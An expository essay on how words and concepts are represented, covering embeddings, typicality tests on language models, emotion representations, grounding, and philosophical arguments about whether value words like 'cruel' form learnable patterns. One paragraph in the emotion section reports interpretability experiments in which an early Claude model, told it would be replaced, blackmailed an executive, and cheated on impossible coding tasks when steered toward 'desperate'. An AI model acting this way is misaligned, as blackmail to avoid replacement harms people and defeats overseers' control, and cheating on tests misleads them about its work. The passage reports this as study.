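
Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Erk (2010), in *What Is Word Meaning, Really?*, describes the simplest way to use this pattern. A computer counts how often each word in a large collection of text occurs near certain other words. The counts serve as coordinates, so every word becomes a point in a space. The counts below are invented.

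| | near "nest" | near "sing" | near "ice" | near "nail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| sparrow | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| penguin | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths, so a rare word can be close to a common one. We multiply the matching counts, add up the products and divide by the product of the two lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 5 for all four lists. The cosine for "robin" and "sparrow" is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It is 16/25 = 0.64 for "robin" and "penguin", and 0 for "robin" and "hammer". The birds are close together, with the penguin further out, although the computer has no information about birds except the words around their names.

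Language models learn by predicting words rather than counting them in this way, but the effect is similar. If much the same words follow "robin" and "sparrow", accurate predictions after both will be much the same, which is easiest to achieve if the two words have similar embeddings. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers in an embedding, unlike the features that Rosch's volunteers listed.

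A single list of numbers for each word combines all the word's uses, even when they differ in meaning, as in "catch a ball" and "catch a cold". Erk describes a solution she developed with Sebastian Padó, which combines the numbers for "catch" with a summary of the other verbs that take the same object. Suppose "catch" occurs 4 times near "thrown" and 4 times near "fever", giving (4, 4). If the verbs that go with "ball" have the summary (6, 0), adding it gives (10, 4) for "catch" in "catch a ball". If the verbs that go with "cold" have the summary (0, 6), "catch" in "catch a cold" becomes (4, 10). The verb "contract", at (0, 5), should be closer to the second, because it can replace "catch" in "catch a cold" but not in "catch a ball". Its cosine is 0.93 with the second and 0.37 with the first.

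Current models make adjustments like this for every word they process. Each of a model's stacked layers changes a word's embedding according to the words around it. "Ball" can therefore have different embeddings in "the player ran to the ball" and "the debutante ran to the ball", even though the verb is the same. Researchers call a word's initial embedding "static" and the later ones "contextual".

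### Rosch's categories in forty models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025, revised 2026), Shani, Soffer and colleagues tested whether embeddings reproduce the categories that psychologists studied in the 1970s. They combined the items from two of Rosch's studies with those from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then took embeddings of the items from more than forty models and used a program to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, without using the category labels.

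The researchers compared the clusters with the categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. At each model's best layer, the score averaged about 0.55. BERT, an older model with 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In OLMo-7B, most of the agreement appeared in the first 100,000 of the 557,000 training steps they examined.

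The 0.55 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the human categories to choose the best layer. Their results for static embeddings are also hard to reconcile. They report an average of about 0.45, but no model in a detailed table scores above 0.3 on any of the three sets of items, and several large models score close to zero. The contextual embeddings clearly contain a good deal of information about human categories, but the exact amount is less certain.

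Shani and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce typicality. They measured how close each item was to its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. The correlations were mostly below 0.2. The researchers conclude that models learn roughly where category boundaries lie but miss much of the structure inside them.

They explain this by a difference in how people and models compress information. Their formula adds two costs, and a lower total is better:

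L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

The first cost is complexity, the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is:

I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| log₂|C_c|

Here |X| is the number of items and |C_c| is the number in cluster *c*. With eight items in two clusters of four, complexity is 3 − (4 × 2 + 4 × 2)/8 = 1 bit, the same amount of information that two words gave about eight colours. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. The weight β was 1 in the main comparison.

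The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because the extra detail helps them reason flexibly.

This comparison favours the models' clusters because the clustering program chooses them to keep distortion low in the model's own embedding space. Nearly any other grouping will look inefficient in that space. Suppose four items are at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11, and people group the first with the third and the second with the fourth. The program groups the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, but the distortion is 0.25 for the program's grouping and 25 for the people's. When Zaslavsky and colleagues studied a similar trade-off for colour words, they used a space based on how people perceive colour, and found that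 human vocabularies were close to optimal.

The typicality result is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on the measure. A category's name isn't used like the names of its members. For example, people usually talk about sitting on chairs but buying furniture. An encyclopedia may point out that a penguin is a bird, while few writers bother to say that a robin is one. The captions of the typicality tables describe a different measure, the distance from each item to the centre of its category. That would be closer to what Rosch and Mervis meant by family resemblance. An item could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

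The choice of embedding matters too. Many models split words into fragments, and the Llama models use an average of 2.2 fragments for each item. An item's static embedding is the average of its fragments' embeddings, before any layer has combined them into a word. Shani and colleagues report that the number of fragments doesn't explain their results, but such an average is still a poor guide to what the whole model has learned. They also found weak correlations in contextual embeddings, but they took these embeddings from the layer that best separated the categories. If that layer draws all the birds together, it may be the worst place to look for differences between them.

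The simplest systems did better. Word2Vec, a 2013 system that gives each word a single fixed embedding, had correlations with typicality of 0.35 to 0.44 on the three sets of items. So even a basic method can recover some information about typicality from text. Most of the low-scoring models were decoders, which predict each word from the ones before it, as the models behind chatbots do. The test left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because outsiders can't see their embeddings.

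### What models say when asked

Researchers can study closed models by their answers, and they can also measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports a test of this second kind in Italian, using sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". The test compared the examples of a category that people had thought of most and least readily. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was almost 20% more accurate when the two examples differed greatly in how readily people thought of them than when they differed little. Models therefore seem to detect clear differences in typicality more accurately than slight ones.

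In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, while in published norms 31% of people named an oak first when they listed trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

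Word frequency doesn't explain the models' favourites. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" less than 1%. Only 14 of the 96 categories had a favourite that was also the most common word among the answers given.

The census measures how much answers vary, not how a concept is organised, so its results may not contradict Shani's, even though the models seem to have very strong prototypes. If a hundred people all think an oak is a slightly better example of a tree than a maple, and each names the best example, all hundred will say "oak", although they all consider maples a close second. The models' second choices suggest that they do rank other members. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, for instance, it said "mustard" 91% of the time.

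The comparison with people is also loose. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, while each model was asked the same question eight times and gave one answer each time. To check whether the repetition mattered, Parikh gave each model one vote in each of the 14 categories for which he had full human data. The models' answers were still more concentrated, with the top answer taking 75% of their votes, compared with 34% for people.

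Part of the tendency to give the most popular answer comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% after developers trained the model on example responses. But the original text predictor had already ranked the popular answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, and this figure did not rise. The model had learned from text to rank answers such as "oak" and "hammer" first, and the later training made it give them more consistently.

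Understanding a sentence, unlike naming a tree, often means using context to choose between a word's senses. Erk reported in 2010 that the best systems picked the right dictionary sense 73% to 77% of the time. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) found that leading models reach about 95% when they choose from a list of senses in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. On the hardest cases, three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging fine distinctions into broader senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy.

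Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from drawing boundaries where usage has none. Erk and her colleagues had earlier asked three people to rate from 1 to 5 how well each sense of a word fitted, instead of asking them to choose one. For a sentence about a book that "provoked arguments in America", all three gave 4 or 5 to both "controversy" and "debate", but only one gave a high rating to "statement". A test that accepts only one answer can't show whether a model recognises that two senses fit equally well.

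### Lions, mosquitoes and "slightly"

People agree that lions have manes but not that lions are male, although more lions are male than have manes. Linguists call such statements generics. Whether people accept one depends on how common the property is in the category and on how well it distinguishes the category from others, which is a version of Rosch's cue validity. Ryu and colleagues (2022) took a set of generics from an earlier study, asked people to rate them, and summarised the judgments of statements about properties with the formula

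A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

where *A* is acceptance on a scale from −3 to 3, *P* is how common the property is from 0 to 100, and *C* is how distinctive it is from −3 to 3. If *P* is 10, raising *C* from −1 to 2 raises acceptance from −2.47 to 0.71. If *P* is 90, the same change only raises it from 1.53 to 2.31. Distinctiveness therefore matters most for rare properties, which is why people accept that mosquitoes carry malaria.

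In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for the same ratings. The models' acceptance also depended on both factors, and distinctiveness again tended to matter more for rare properties, though this interaction was rarely reliable in individual models. Like people, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but isn't characteristic of them.

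People also seem to accept a generic statement on less evidence if the property is dangerous or otherwise striking. The models recognised which properties were striking, but this hardly affected their answers, which depended mostly on whether they rated the statement as factually true. They had learned much of the pattern in people's judgments but not this tendency, which may come from needing to avoid dangerous things. That explanation is speculative, and developers' efforts to make models accurate could also explain the difference.

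Vague words also test whether models make fine distinctions. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and had it set a percentage. With randomness turned off, ten such words produced only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "moderately" gave 45% and the two strongest words gave 70%.

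When Tabach also told the model the current percentage, that number affected the result much more than the word did. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. People's use of words depends on context too. Labov's volunteers were more likely to call a container a bowl if they imagined mashed potatoes in it. It would be more worrying if people reliably distinguished "slightly" from "somewhat" without context, but Tabach did not test people. He also used only one model and one task.

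### Directions for 171 emotions

Researchers can learn what a model does with a concept from its answers, and can take measurements inside the model to see whether the concept affects anything else. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) describes such a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. The researchers reported finding a pattern of internal activity for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding".

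They first had Claude write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. There were 205,200 in all, twelve for every combination of an emotion and one of a hundred topics. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity as a long list of numbers, starting from the fiftieth word or word fragment of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion they averaged the lists, then subtracted the average for all emotions:

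direction for *e* = average activity in stories about *e* − average activity in all the stories

Finally, they removed the main patterns that also occur in emotionally neutral conversations. The result is a direction in the space of the model's activity. The more the activity points that way at a given moment, the more strongly the model represents that emotion.

This method would produce a direction for any set of stories, even stories unrelated to emotion, so the 171 directions are not evidence by themselves. Better evidence is that, on a large collection of other documents, each direction was most active in passages clearly related to its emotion. When a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, the activity for "afraid" rose and the activity for "calm" fell as the dose became more dangerous. The messages differed only in that number, so the model was not just responding to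 emotional words.

The directions are also arranged much as psychologists would expect. Earlier researchers had described human feelings using two general scales, pleasantness and arousal. The line that captures the most variation between the directions accounts for about 27% of it, and an emotion's position on that line correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is. A second line accounts for about 14% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

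Anthropic tested whether the directions affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activity while it runs. In one test, an early version of the model acted as an email assistant. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of such scenarios. Adding the direction for "desperate" raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate amounts of "anger" also raised it, but with large amounts the model told the whole company about the affair and so could no longer use it for blackmail. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, "desperate" made the model cheat more often, sometimes with no sign of emotion in what it wrote.

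These results concern the model's representations of emotion concepts and, as Anthropic says, don't show that the model feels anything. A novelist needs the concept of desperation to write about a desperate character but doesn't need to be desperate. The steering experiments suggest that the model uses such concepts to determine what the character it is playing would do next, as well as to process other people's text.

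Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, looked for the same structure in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that researchers can examine freely. He repeated the extraction on a version that had not been trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The leading line again accounted for about 27% of the variation and correlated with pleasantness at 0.72. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, as strong as in Claude, but it appeared only with the full list of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

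A second study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), covered six versions of Gemma 2. The correlation with pleasantness was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six, while the correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. Static embeddings gave a correlation of about 0.5 with pleasantness but almost none with arousal. Much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions is therefore available from the words alone, while arousal depends more on how the model combines them.

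All those stories came from Claude, whose writing may present emotions more neatly than people do. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used comments that people wrote on Reddit. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, they found a V-shaped arrangement, with neutral feelings at the point and stronger pleasant and unpleasant feelings along the two arms. People's ratings of emotion words have a similar shape. But Choi and Weber trained on comments that the models had labelled correctly, which were only about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral and probably overrepresent clear emotions.

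These results do not show that emotions form separate clusters inside the models. The researchers started with labels and compared one average for each emotion, or measured how well a classifier could tell two labels apart. As with Azari's brain scans, such methods can succeed even if the individual cases would not form groups without labels. When Hollowell sorted the 171 averages into ten families, the families had recognisable centres but no firm boundaries, and about a third of the assignments changed from one run of the program to another.

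### Actions and impossible events

Most of these tests use nouns or emotion words. Verbs should be harder if Gentner is right that the world does less to determine their boundaries. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the closely related question of whether models distinguish events by how possible they are. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical.

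For each pair of these types, they subtracted the model's activity for one sentence from its activity for a matched sentence and averaged the differences, much as in the emotion studies. The resulting directions told the types apart in new sentences better than the sentences' overall probabilities did, at least in models with two billion or more adjustable numbers. This held even for pairs that contain the same words, such as "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher". As models grew or trained for longer, they first separated nonsense from everything else, and later the improbable from the impossible.

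Lepori and colleagues then used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The figures below are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Event | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Clean a road | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Clean a cloud | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 0.25 | 0.05 |

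Events on which people disagreed lay between the clusters for the clearer types, as the cluster account predicts. The researchers had fitted their predictions to people's answers about other events, so the match shows that the model's activity contains the information needed to predict people's answers, but not that the model's own boundaries between types are in the same place.

The test also reveals more about events than about verbs, because it measures whether someone could clean a cloud rather than whether wiping away fingerprints is a good example of cleaning. A test closer to Majid's study of cutting and breaking would describe many such events to a model, record which verb it used for each, and check whether its choices varied along the same dimensions as those of human speakers.

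### Words without eyes or hands

Everything so far could be true of a system that knows how words relate to each other but not what they refer to. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this problem, known as the grounding problem, to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

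The objection implies that models should miss certain features. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of several models. PolyU (2025), the university of some of the researchers, lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered general qualities such as pleasantness, sensory ones such as how strongly people experience something by touch or smell, and motor ones such as how much an action involves the hands. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the general qualities, less close on the sensory ones and least close on the motor ones.

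Those models are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including colour, taste, movement, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an expected maximum of about 0.89. Larger models did better. This test differs from Xu's, so the results can't show how much models have improved, but current models can evidently give fairly human answers about qualities they have not experienced.

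The gap was much wider when Chlapanis and colleagues asked each model to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: sensations and movements, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer feelings. The words that prompted each type of answer also differed between models and people. No model's pattern across the words correlated with people's at more than 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

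That last figure compares group averages, which are steadier than any one person's answers, so it sets a demanding standard. But noise isn't the whole explanation, because the models resembled each other more than they resembled people. If asked, a model can link justice to emotion, but its answers don't mention emotion as readily as a person's would. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because the information is in the text but models don't use it the way people use their experience.

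People put a lot of sensory information into words, including information about colour. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) reports that GPT-4's judgments of how strongly colours go with a concept had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's. GPT-4 matched people best on concepts that they associate with a few specific colours. But even perfect agreement would not show that a system knows what yellow looks like, which is different from knowing that lemons go with yellow.

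If missing senses cause the gap, training on images should narrow it. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which visual training helped with pairs of concrete words but did little for abstract ones. Shani's typicality test included two versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The part of CLIP that processes text had correlations of about 0.53 with typicality on Rosch's 1973 items, the highest in the study. But that set had only 48 items, and on the two larger sets CLIP scored 0.28 to 0.32, below Word2Vec, which was trained only on text. Training on images clearly helps models match people on how things look, but the evidence that it improves the structure of their categories is weak.

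Bender and Koller would say that a model's words refer to nothing, even if its ratings were perfect. Putnam's and Burge's arguments suggest a possible reply. A person can talk about arthritis while being wrong about what it is, and can refer to euglena without having seen any, because other people connect the words to those things. A model's words come from people who have seen robins and caught colds, so the words may refer to the same things when the model uses them. This depends on whether taking words from a community's writing is enough for them to refer, or whether a speaker must also intend to use them as the community does. A model that can recognise a robin in a photograph has a more direct connection to robins, but even people learn most of what they know about justice or euglena without looking at examples.

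The missing senses probably matter more for some categories than for others. "Kick" and "push" differ in forces that people feel in their own limbs, and Xu's models did worst on motor qualities. Theft depends on ownership and permission, which people usually explain in words.

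## Do value words pick out a pattern that examples could teach?

People can usually say why taking a book was theft: it belonged to someone else, who had not agreed. It is harder to say what makes an act cruel. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Margaret Little, who says that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid from a patient's back, is painful but not cruel. If the cruel acts Little lists have nothing else in common, it is unclear how anyone could learn the word from such examples and apply it to a new case.

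### Thick and thin words

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick term because it both describes and evaluates. "Good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" are thin terms, which evaluate but describe very little. If we hear only that someone did something bad, we learn almost nothing about what happened, whereas "selfish" would tell us that they put their own interests ahead of other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985, though R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction in 1952. It isn't always clear whether a word is thick. "Honest", for example, may be purely descriptive.

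The cluster account suggests a simple theory of thick terms. The descriptive part of "tactful" would be a region of similar acts, and the evaluative part would be approval of those acts. Hare's theory was close to this. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) reconstructs it as the view that an act is tactful if it has certain descriptive features and is good because it has them. Anyone who judges one act good for having those features must judge every other act with the same features good too. On this theory, someone who didn't care about tact could still learn which acts to call tactful by working out the features from examples.

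### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell challenged theories of this kind in 1981. He imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share the values behind it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of "lewd" and someone who can't even imagine sharing the sexual morality that the word expresses. If "lewd" combined a description with a separate attitude, this person could learn the description alone and apply the word to the same things as the community. McDowell thought that an outsider could not do this, so the word could not be split into those two parts.

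McDowell's explanation was that there may be no descriptive pattern for the outsider to find. He accepted that if two acts match in every descriptive detail, including motives and consequences, then both are cruel or neither is. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. But it doesn't make cruel acts similar to each other. Lottery tickets meet the same condition, since two tickets with the same number both win or both lose, but past winning numbers don't help predict the next one.

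The shapelessness thesis holds that the things an evaluative word applies to share no similarity that we can state without evaluative words. McDowell meant it to cover thin terms as well as thick ones.

Väyrynen distinguishes weak and strong versions of the thesis. On the weak version, no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel". Such a pattern could still exist, just as all water is H₂O although people understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered this. On the strong version, there is no pattern to discover. Only the strong version is a problem for learning from examples, because a learner can use any pattern that exists, whether or not it is part of the word's meaning.

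The usual evidence is cases where one more fact changes the verdict. In Simon Kirchin's example, not sharing chocolate with a young child who badly wants some might be cruel. Not sharing can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, but sharing might be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Roberts points out that we can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed or by staying and drawing attention to ourselves. Even a rude interruption can be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder.

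These cases are good evidence that no single feature makes an act kind or tactful. They are weaker evidence that there is no pattern, because each change of verdict results from a descriptive fact, such as the risk to the child's teeth, and readers easily follow the change. Roberts accepts that nobody has established the thesis. Väyrynen says the strongest conclusion he has seen anyone openly defend is that the thesis may be true for all we know.

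The outsider might also fail because there is a descriptive pattern but it is too complicated for most outsiders to spot. This could be so if "tactful" means roughly that an act is good because of some features to do with other people's feelings, without specifying which. Roberts grants that on this view an outsider would be very unlikely to master the word, though it would not be impossible. We can't tell from McDowell's thought experiment which explanation is right, because he asks us to imagine that the outsider fails but not why.

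### The pattern argument

The best-known argument against shapelessness comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They begin with someone who breaks a promise. We think this was wrong until we learn that breaking the promise saved a life. We change our minds again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Descriptive facts drive the judgment at every stage. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of their case, which we can put in six steps:

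1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it to new cases, and they largely agree about them.
3. They must therefore have learned something that connects the new cases with the old ones.
4. Whether an act is right depends on descriptive facts about it.
5. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the old cases would be no guide to the new ones.
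6. Right acts therefore share a descriptive pattern, even if nobody can put it into words.

A calculation shows why step 5 is plausible. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe 2²⁰ different acts, or just over a million. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each one was right. Someone who had memorised the answers for a thousand acts would have to guess the rest and would get about half of them wrong. Two such people would disagree on about half of the new cases. People agree far more than that about unprovoked torture or returning a lost wallet, so they can't be guessing.

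Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to the way people argue. We ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and we ask people who reject contraception as unnatural why they accept spectacles. These questions would be pointless if we didn't expect cases that get different moral verdicts to differ in some relevant descriptive way.

The pattern they have in mind can be complicated. It may even be disjunctive, which means that every right act has at least one of several features, such as F1, F2 or F3, but none of these features belongs to all right acts.

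### How particularists reply

Moral particularists deny that general principles can capture morality, and many of them accept shapelessness. Tsu defends the particularists by looking for other explanations of how people handle new cases.

One of his replies is that moral concepts may be family resemblance concepts, like Wittgenstein's "game". He warns that it is too easy to find something in common if we allow any list of alternatives. All acts of stealing and killing share the property of being either stealing or killing, but that doesn't help us classify the next case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports wide agreement that supervenience guarantees some enormous disjunction covering all and only the right acts. Neither particularists nor generalists count this disjunction as a moral principle, because it includes irrelevant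 details and explains nothing.

Tsu borrows another reply from Jay Garfield, who argued that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear. Nobody has stated a short, clear pattern even for games. But people learn plenty of patterns they cannot state. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, though they couldn't state the rule for ordering adjectives.

Tsu also uses Rosch's work, following the particularist Jonathan Dancy. If people learn "bird" from the features of typical birds, they can classify new birds without finding anything that all birds share. They may instead learn defaults, rules that hold unless something overrides them. We assume that a bird called Tweety can fly until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, we might assume that breaking a promise is wrong until we learn that it saved a life.

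These replies count against a definition of "right" but not against a pattern. In the earlier scoring example, no list of necessary features determined what was a bird, but all the birds scored at least 7.5. Scoring at least 7.5 is a descriptive property, and the rule used it to classify new animals. If people learn "right" by comparing acts with descriptive prototypes, then right acts share the property of being close enough to those prototypes. Dancy's use of Rosch therefore supports most of what Jackson, Pettit and Smith wanted to show.

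McDowell's own account fits the strong thesis better. He thought that people can apply a word to new cases because they share a form of life, which includes a sense of what matters, what is funny and what counts as an insult. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, while someone from elsewhere could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common and still not understand why the term applies. Roberts likewise holds that being tactful is what unites tactful acts, and that people recognise this by evaluating each case.

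This explains where the outsider goes wrong, but it doesn't fully answer step 3. The Chinese observer still has to reach a verdict from what the man does and what he means by it. A human brain can't store a separate answer for every possible act, so it must treat many different acts alike. A form of life may determine which acts people treat alike, but then the pattern depends on their shared responses, and anyone who could model those responses could follow it.

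Tsu's example of jade shows that whether a word picks out a pattern depends on what we count as a pattern. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions. Tsu takes this as evidence that people can apply one word consistently to things that are not alike. But a learner who stored one cluster for each mineral would have no difficulty learning the word. Tsu also asks what measure of similarity Jackson, Pettit and Smith are using, since jadeite and nephrite are alike on some measures and not on others. Goodman raised the same question, and until someone answers it, any claim about whether right acts are alike will be unclear.

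The pattern argument relies on people's agreement, so it supports only a pattern in the acts that people call right. This limit matters more than any of these replies. If a whole community can be mistaken about what is right, as slave-owning societies were, the acts that really are right may follow a different pattern or none. Examples labelled by such a community would also teach its mistakes.

### Are value words a special case?

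Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it is real, has little to do with values. Philosophers believed in it because we can't say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. But we also struggle to say what painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, and "painful" describes without evaluating. Philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" and "red". Väyrynen finds the same thing in biology, where a bodily structure can keep its role when the genes and processes that produce it change, so terms for such structures may have no equivalent in the vocabulary of genes and molecules.

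If he is right, the difficulty of defining "cruel" gives no special reason to doubt that people can learn it from examples, because they learn "horse" and "painful" that way. "Cruel" may still be harder to learn than "horse", since horses form a visible cluster and people who disagree about a horse can look at it.

Väyrynen also thinks that some of the apparent shapelessness comes from context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee are very different ages, so a list of old things looks chaotic until we know what each was compared with. "Selfish" may work similarly. Suppose that in one setting a choice is selfish if it deprives other people of at least 10 more units of happiness than the chooser gains. Someone who takes 5 units for themselves when they could have given others 12 is not selfish, because the difference is only 7. Between close friends the limit might be 3, and the same choice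 would be selfish. A learner who mixed examples from both settings would find no clean boundary, although each setting has an exact one.

This works best for words that depend on one quantity. "Good philosopher" depends on several, such as originality, clarity and rigour, and people disagree about how to weigh them. Väyrynen replies that once the context has settled the weights, as it must for a hiring committee, we can use them to judge new candidates. Some contexts don't settle the weights, but in those that do, he thinks the same reasoning seems to apply to words such as "courageous" and "morally good".

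### No definition, no cluster or no pattern

"Shapeless" can express three different claims, and separating them clarifies much of this dispute. The first is that a value word has no short definition in descriptive terms. The second is that the things it applies to form no compact cluster in a given similarity space. The third, and strongest, is that those things follow no descriptive pattern at all.

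Everyday words usually have no short definition, and the cluster account began as a response to that. It is a more serious problem if a word's examples don't form a compact cluster, but whether they do depends on the space used to represent them. In a very simple moral code, for example, the only relevant features might be whether we touch someone and whether they want us to.

| | Touch (1 = yes) | Wanted (1 = yes) | Verdict |
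|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing a stranger | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Ignoring the outstretched hand of someone who is drowning | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| Hugging a friend who wants a hug | 1 | 1 | Acceptable |
| Leaving alone someone who wants to be left alone | 0 | 0 | Acceptable |

The average of the two wrong acts is (0.5, 0.5), and so is the average of the two acceptable ones, so a learner who stores one prototype for each verdict can't tell the two kinds of act apart. But the code has a simple pattern, which is that we should do what the other person wants. If we add a feature for whether the act matches the person's wishes, that feature alone separates right from wrong. A learner who stored all four cases would classify them correctly without it.

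The example also bears on Dancy's main argument for particularism, the holism of reasons. According to holism, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against it in another. That a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral. In the table, touching someone likewise makes one act acceptable and another wrong. Dancy's critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that such reversals may follow rules, and those in the table do. Holism is a problem for simple scoring rules that give each feature a fixed weight, but not for every way of learning from examples.

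If value words followed no pattern at all, learning them from examples would be impossible, as in the coin-toss example. But the claim that there is no pattern is also the hardest to support, because failing to find one in one set of features doesn't show that there is none in a richer set.

### The dentist and the torturer

A dentist and a torturer can look very similar, since both may lean over someone in a chair and cause pain with a sharp instrument. The table compares them with two people who cause no physical pain, a bully who mocks a classmate and a friend who teases in fun. The features are chosen for illustration.

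| | Torturer | Dentist | Bully | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a sharp instrument | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causes physical pain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes fun of the person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants the person to suffer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has the person's consent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does the person some good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The torturer matches the dentist on all three surface features and the bully on none. Adding intention, consent and benefit makes the torturer equally close to both, since he now differs from each on three features. To group the two cruel acts together, the learner must also give the new features more weight. If each new feature counts double, the torturer is 6 units from the dentist but only 3 from the bully.

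A learner who knew which of these acts people call cruel could work out how much weight to give each feature. Intention, consent and benefit match the labels exactly, while each surface feature occurs in one cruel act and one harmless one. The outsider could therefore make some progress by watching which acts the insiders condemn, but the insiders have to use their values to supply those labels.

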